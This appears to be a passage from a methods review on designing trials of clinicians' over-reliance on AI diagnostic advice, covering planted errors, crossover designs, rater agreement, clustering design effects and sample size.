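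A high error rate, such as the three flawed cases out of six in Qazi and colleagues' study, yields more data on over-reliance but may also make participants suspicious. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues first showed their 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Starting with correct suggestions only roughly imitates how months of good advice might affect a doctor's vigilance.

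Researchers can use errors the AI makes naturally or plant their own. Natural errors are realistic, but they tend to occur on hard cases, and researchers cannot choose which reasoning accompanies which answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step group, every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation, so the experiment could not show how radiologists respond to a good argument for a wrong answer.

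Researchers can create any combination they need by planting errors, but the errors must be plausible. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) offers a method that a trial with clinicians could copy in full, although the study used it to test AI models. The study graded wrong diagnoses by quality. For each one, a fifth-year medical student wrote five supporting arguments that were consistent with the case, and an experienced clinician corrected any that were implausible. The study also presented the most plausible wrong diagnoses without arguments, to see how much the arguments added.

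Researchers can also use natural errors while controlling their frequency. Xu, Hu and colleagues drew each layperson's 12 photographs from a pool of 82 so that the model was right on exactly ten, which was close to its usual accuracy. Researchers could also run a language model many times on each case and keep the cases it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. One doctor could then see the right answer and another the wrong one for the same patient. Both answers would come from the model, and case difficulty would not confound the comparison. However, the trial would miss errors that the model makes every time.

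### Recording a first answer

If a doctor records her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, researchers can tell whether the advice changed her mind. In the trial by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, these initial diagnoses showed that physicians who were right at first received a wrong diagnosis from the AI in only 48 of 736 decisions.

Asking doctors for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice also changes their behaviour, because it gives them an opinion to defend and a second attempt at the case. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. A trial that always asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate both how much the AI helps and how much it harms in a clinic where its advice appears with the patient's notes.

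To avoid this, researchers can have a separate group diagnose the same cases without AI. The researchers then know how often doctors would have been right unaided, but not which doctors changed their minds. They can also randomize the order, as Xu, Hu and colleagues did. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) likewise compares advice that specialists see after an independent diagnosis with advice they receive while still reasoning.

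### Different doctors or the same ones

In a between-subject trial, each doctor sees only one display, so she cannot guess what the researchers are comparing. But the groups may differ in skill by chance. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, which had 23 to 30 radiologists per group, and suggest a crossover, in which each doctor uses more than one display.

Testing the same doctors under every condition doesn't isolate the effect of any one condition if they all follow the same order. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again with AI help on the same day. Some of their improvement could have come from seeing the cases a second time. The melanoma study by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues has the same weakness because its phases ran in a fixed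 order, and Berger and colleagues note that one of its 15 moles was a repeat.

A better crossover uses two sets of cases. Half of the doctors see set A with reasons and set B without, and the other half see the reverse. No doctor sees the same case twice, and each doctor's judgments with reasons can be compared with her own judgments without them. Carry-over is still a risk, because a doctor who notices a made-up family history in the AI's reasons may later distrust answers shown without reasons. Varying the order lets researchers check for carry-over but does not remove it.

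### What participants know, how they answer and how long they have

People behave differently if they merely believe that an AI is helping them. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that this belief made decisions easier even when researchers had described the AI negatively. Every group should therefore receive the same description of the system. The description should include the AI's accuracy on the study's cases, because a doctor who doesn't know it may overestimate the system and follow too much of its advice, even if she evaluates its arguments well. Researchers should tell participants that the AI makes mistakes, but wait until the study is over to reveal which answers were wrong and where they altered the AI's reasons.

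Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the list can remind a doctor of a diagnosis she would not have considered. Free-text answers avoid this but are harder to mark. Spitzer and colleagues counted "metabolic toxicity" as wrong when the diagnosis was manganese poisoning, then repeated the analysis with credit for partly correct answers and found similar results. Xu, Hu and colleagues made marking easier with a text box that completed the names of 445 skin diseases.

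Some trials, including Qazi and colleagues', score a doctor's whole written answer. This captures more of the doctor's thinking, but doctors can also earn points by copying the AI's findings. The share of the AI's wrong diagnoses that doctors adopt measures reliance more directly.

Reading takes time, so a generous limit favours long explanations. Spitzer and colleagues set a minimum of ten seconds per case and no maximum. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), run in a working primary care clinic, did not show physicians the reasoning traces, largely because they could not have read them before seeing their patients. The researchers also doubt that traces would improve diagnosis, because the model's confidence in its traces did not track its accuracy. This evidence is indirect, since no physician in the study read a trace. A trial could test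 the question directly by giving physicians the traces and a realistic amount of time, and recording how they use that time.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A trial with several displays, two orders, and both right and wrong advice allows many comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so readers can tell planned tests from chance findings. The plan should name the main comparison, define an AI error, and specify how the researchers will handle doctors who drop out.

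Drop-outs matter because the display may cause people to quit. Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to join Spitzer and colleagues' study, 42 did not finish, 11 failed an attention check and two were duplicate entries. The researchers had registered their exclusion rules, so they could not choose whom to exclude after seeing the results. But if long explanations had made impatient readers give up, the groups that remained would no longer have been comparable. Reporting drop-outs for each display would reveal this.

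Qazi and colleagues registered their trial in April 2025, before it began. They planned for 25 doctors in each group and a smallest detectable difference of eight points. The public entry lists the main outcome, but the analysis plan is available only on request, so readers cannot check from the registry how the researchers planned to handle six answers from the same doctor.

### Establishing that the reasoning is sound

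To compare the effects of sound and flawed reasons, researchers must be able to tell them apart. Rubrics give physicians a common standard for this. Educators developed Revised-IDEA to score the notes that trainees write when they admit a patient. It covers the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, and the explanations for the leading diagnosis and its alternatives. With CLEVER, which was designed for language models, doctors compare outputs without knowing which model wrote them, and judge their factual accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness.

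These rubrics suit different tasks. Revised-IDEA scores are higher for complete, well-organised arguments, but such an argument can still rest on an invented blood test. CLEVER includes factual accuracy, but raters choose between two outputs, and the one they prefer may still be unsound. For a trial of error detection, raters should check each stated fact against the case and each step against medical knowledge, then list what is missing.

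Raters should also avoid judging an argument by its conclusion. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) had experts score the accuracy of the descriptions and medical facts separately from the diagnosis. Chanda, Wies and colleagues told physicians to judge whether a source supported the AI's answer, whether or not they thought the answer was correct, and repeated the instruction above every rating. Raters should be independent of the research team, too. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the two physicians who rated the new system's reasoning as more coherent and trustworthy were authors of the paper.

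Even careful experts disagree. Three dermatologists rated Xu, Hu and colleagues' explanations from 1 to 5, and their agreement was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. These figures are kappas, which discount the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters gave the same score 60% of the time and chance alone would produce 31%, kappa would be 0.29/0.69, or 0.42. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual form of Fleiss' kappa, which is used for three or more raters, ignores how far apart the scores are, so a 4 and a 5 count as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 5. The dermatologists may therefore have agreed more closely than the figures suggest. The intraclass correlation used in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* does account for the distance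 between scores. By convention, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor, and good agreement starts at 0.60.

Unreliable ratings make real effects look smaller. Xu, Hu and colleagues averaged the three scores and divided the explanations into high and low quality. Suppose half the explanations are truly good, and this division puts 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones in the right group. If good explanations raise accuracy by 20 points more than bad ones, the study will on average find a difference of only 12 points. This may be one reason explanation quality made so little visible difference to the physicians in that experiment.

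Planting the flaw removes most of this uncertainty, because the researchers know what they changed. They still need experts to confirm that the original argument was sound and that the change introduced an error.

Zhou and colleagues needed about 62 hours of human evaluation for reasoning that a language model could grade in about five. However, the model is reliable only when given reference reasoning, which experts have to write first. Scores also depend on which model does the grading. Large models gave one set of answers average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small models gave the same answers between 0.70 and 0.89. Researchers could use a large model to screen thousands of arguments for obvious faults, but physicians should check every argument that goes into the trial.

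### Ninety-two decisions about four cases

Spitzer and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from 101 radiologists, but only 23 of the radiologists saw step-by-step reasoning, and the AI was wrong in only four of the 20 cases those 23 assessed. The finding that they followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time is therefore based on 92 decisions about four cases.

Those 92 decisions are not 92 independent pieces of evidence. A trusting radiologist may follow all four wrong answers, and a particularly persuasive wrong answer may mislead nearly everyone. Statisticians call this clustering, and here decisions cluster both by reader and by case. The design effect measures how much information is lost:

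design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of decisions in each cluster, and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two decisions from the same cluster are than two decisions picked at random. Dividing the total number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information.

Suppose *ρ* is 0.1 for decisions by the same radiologist and 0.2 for decisions about the same case. Each radiologist made four decisions, so the design effect for radiologists is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. Each case received 23 decisions, so the design effect for cases is 1 + 22 × 0.2 = 5.4. When both apply, the combined design effect is 1 + 0.3 + 4.4 = 5.7.

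| Clustering taken into account | Design effect | Equivalent independent decisions | Approximate 95% range for the 30.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 92 | 21–40% |
| By reader | 1.3 | 71 | 20–41% |
| By case | 5.4 | 17 | 9–52% |
| By both | 5.7 | 16 | 8–53% |

Although these correlations are invented, a study with only four wrong answers does have this weakness. Recruiting more radiologists would barely help, because even 1,000 of them judging the same four cases would provide the equivalent of only about 20 independent decisions. Showing the original 23 radiologists 40 wrong answers instead of four would provide the equivalent of about 99 independent decisions.

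Spitzer and colleagues' main analysis used one average score per radiologist. This accounts for clustering by reader, but its margin of error applies only to new radiologists reading the same 20 cases. An additional mixed-effects analysis also allowed for differences between cases, but only for overall accuracy. Under either analysis, the AI's four wrong answers are too few to represent all the mistakes an AI might make.

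Chanda, Wies and colleagues used far more material. Their physicians made 736 decisions on 320 questions, an average of only 2.3 physicians per question, so no single case could dominate the results. But the study had too few AI errors to estimate precisely how often physicians kept a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. That estimate is based on 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

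Reviews can fail to account for how few wrong AI answers a study includes. Ud Din and colleagues raised the risk-of-bias rating of studies with few clinicians, but did not adjust it for the number of AI errors. A study with 100 doctors and two wrong AI answers would not have its rating raised for size, but would provide very little evidence about over-reliance.

### A convincing trial

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 30%, researchers would need about 350 decisions on wrong advice for each display if every decision were independent. Clustering by doctor and by case raises that number. Using the same doctors and the same cases for every display limits the increase, because a doctor's general trustfulness and a case's general difficulty cancel out when researchers compare the displays. Some clustering remains, because showing reasons may have a larger effect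 on some doctors or cases than on others.

If that remaining correlation is 0.05 for both doctors and cases, and each doctor sees three wrong answers per display while each wrong answer has ten readers per display, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.55. The trial then needs about 540 decisions on wrong advice for each display, which 180 doctors and 54 wrong answers would supply. A specification could look like this:

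| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | 180 practising doctors, some judging cases in their own specialty and some outside it |
| Cases | 216 real cases with confirmed diagnoses; the AI is right on 162 and wrong on 54 |
| AI errors | The model's own mistakes, including some cases it gets right on other runs |
| First two sittings | 18 cases each; every doctor sees 12 bare answers, 12 with the AI's reasons and 12 with empty text |
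| Third sitting | 24 new cases with reasons; researchers plant an error in the reasons for half of the right answers |
| Allocation | Random and balanced, so that each case appears equally often with each display in the first two sittings |
| First answer | Half of the doctors record one before seeing the advice |
| Information | The AI's true accuracy on the study's cases, in the same words for everyone |
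| Answers and time | Free text, marked by physicians who do not know the display; about three minutes per case |
| Main outcomes | Share of wrong answers followed and share of right answers followed, reported separately |
| Analysis | Registered in advance, with doctors and cases both treated as samples from larger populations |

The first two sittings would test whether reasons change how much doctors rely on the AI, and whether empty text has the same effect. Flawed reasons would come last, in the third sitting, so that noticing them could not make doctors suspicious during the main comparison. After each decision in that sitting, doctors would say whether the argument contained an error. If a doctor noticed an error but still followed the AI's correct answer, that would count as good judgement.

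This trial involves 10,800 decisions and about three hours of each doctor's time, so it would be expensive. Researchers with less money could drop the empty text and the third sitting, but not the wrong answers. They should use a pilot study to estimate the correlations, because the calculation depends heavily on them.

Researchers should follow the reporting guidelines for clinical AI. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for randomised trials to cover the version of the AI, how people interacted with it, how its output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of its errors. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early studies of AI in live clinical use. Both govern what researchers report, so a trial can satisfy the checklist and still compare explained AI with no AI, which does not isolate the effect of the explanation.

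### What written cases cannot show

Even this trial would use written cases, or vignettes, and the AI would be wrong in one of every four. An AI in a hospital might be wrong in 2% of cases, and at that rate researchers would need 27,000 decisions per display to collect 540 on wrong advice. Raising the error rate makes the trial feasible, but doctors who see an error every few minutes are probably more alert than those who see one every few days.

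Three sittings also cannot reproduce the conditions of a night shift or the effects of a year of mostly good advice. By then, doctors may have learned where the system is weak, stopped reading its reasons or lost practice at diagnosing alone. To detect these changes, researchers would have to follow the same doctors for months and test them at intervals.

Studies in working clinics can address some of this, but they need outcomes as specific as those used in the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real care in which researchers looked for the AI's influence in physicians' notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with and without the chatbot's help, and the researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt its text directly. But the analysis did not separate right advice from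 wrong, so doctors could still have followed a wrong suggestion for a few patients even though the notes were similar on average.

Patient outcomes are the hardest to measure. If a doctor accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis of pheochromocytoma, a normal blood test may reveal the error within days, but if she accepts a diagnosis of acid reflux in a woman having a heart attack, there may be no time to correct it. A vignette trial counts the two errors equally. To measure the difference, researchers would have to record the tests and treatments that followed each decision and what happened to the patient, in enough patients for rare harms to appear.
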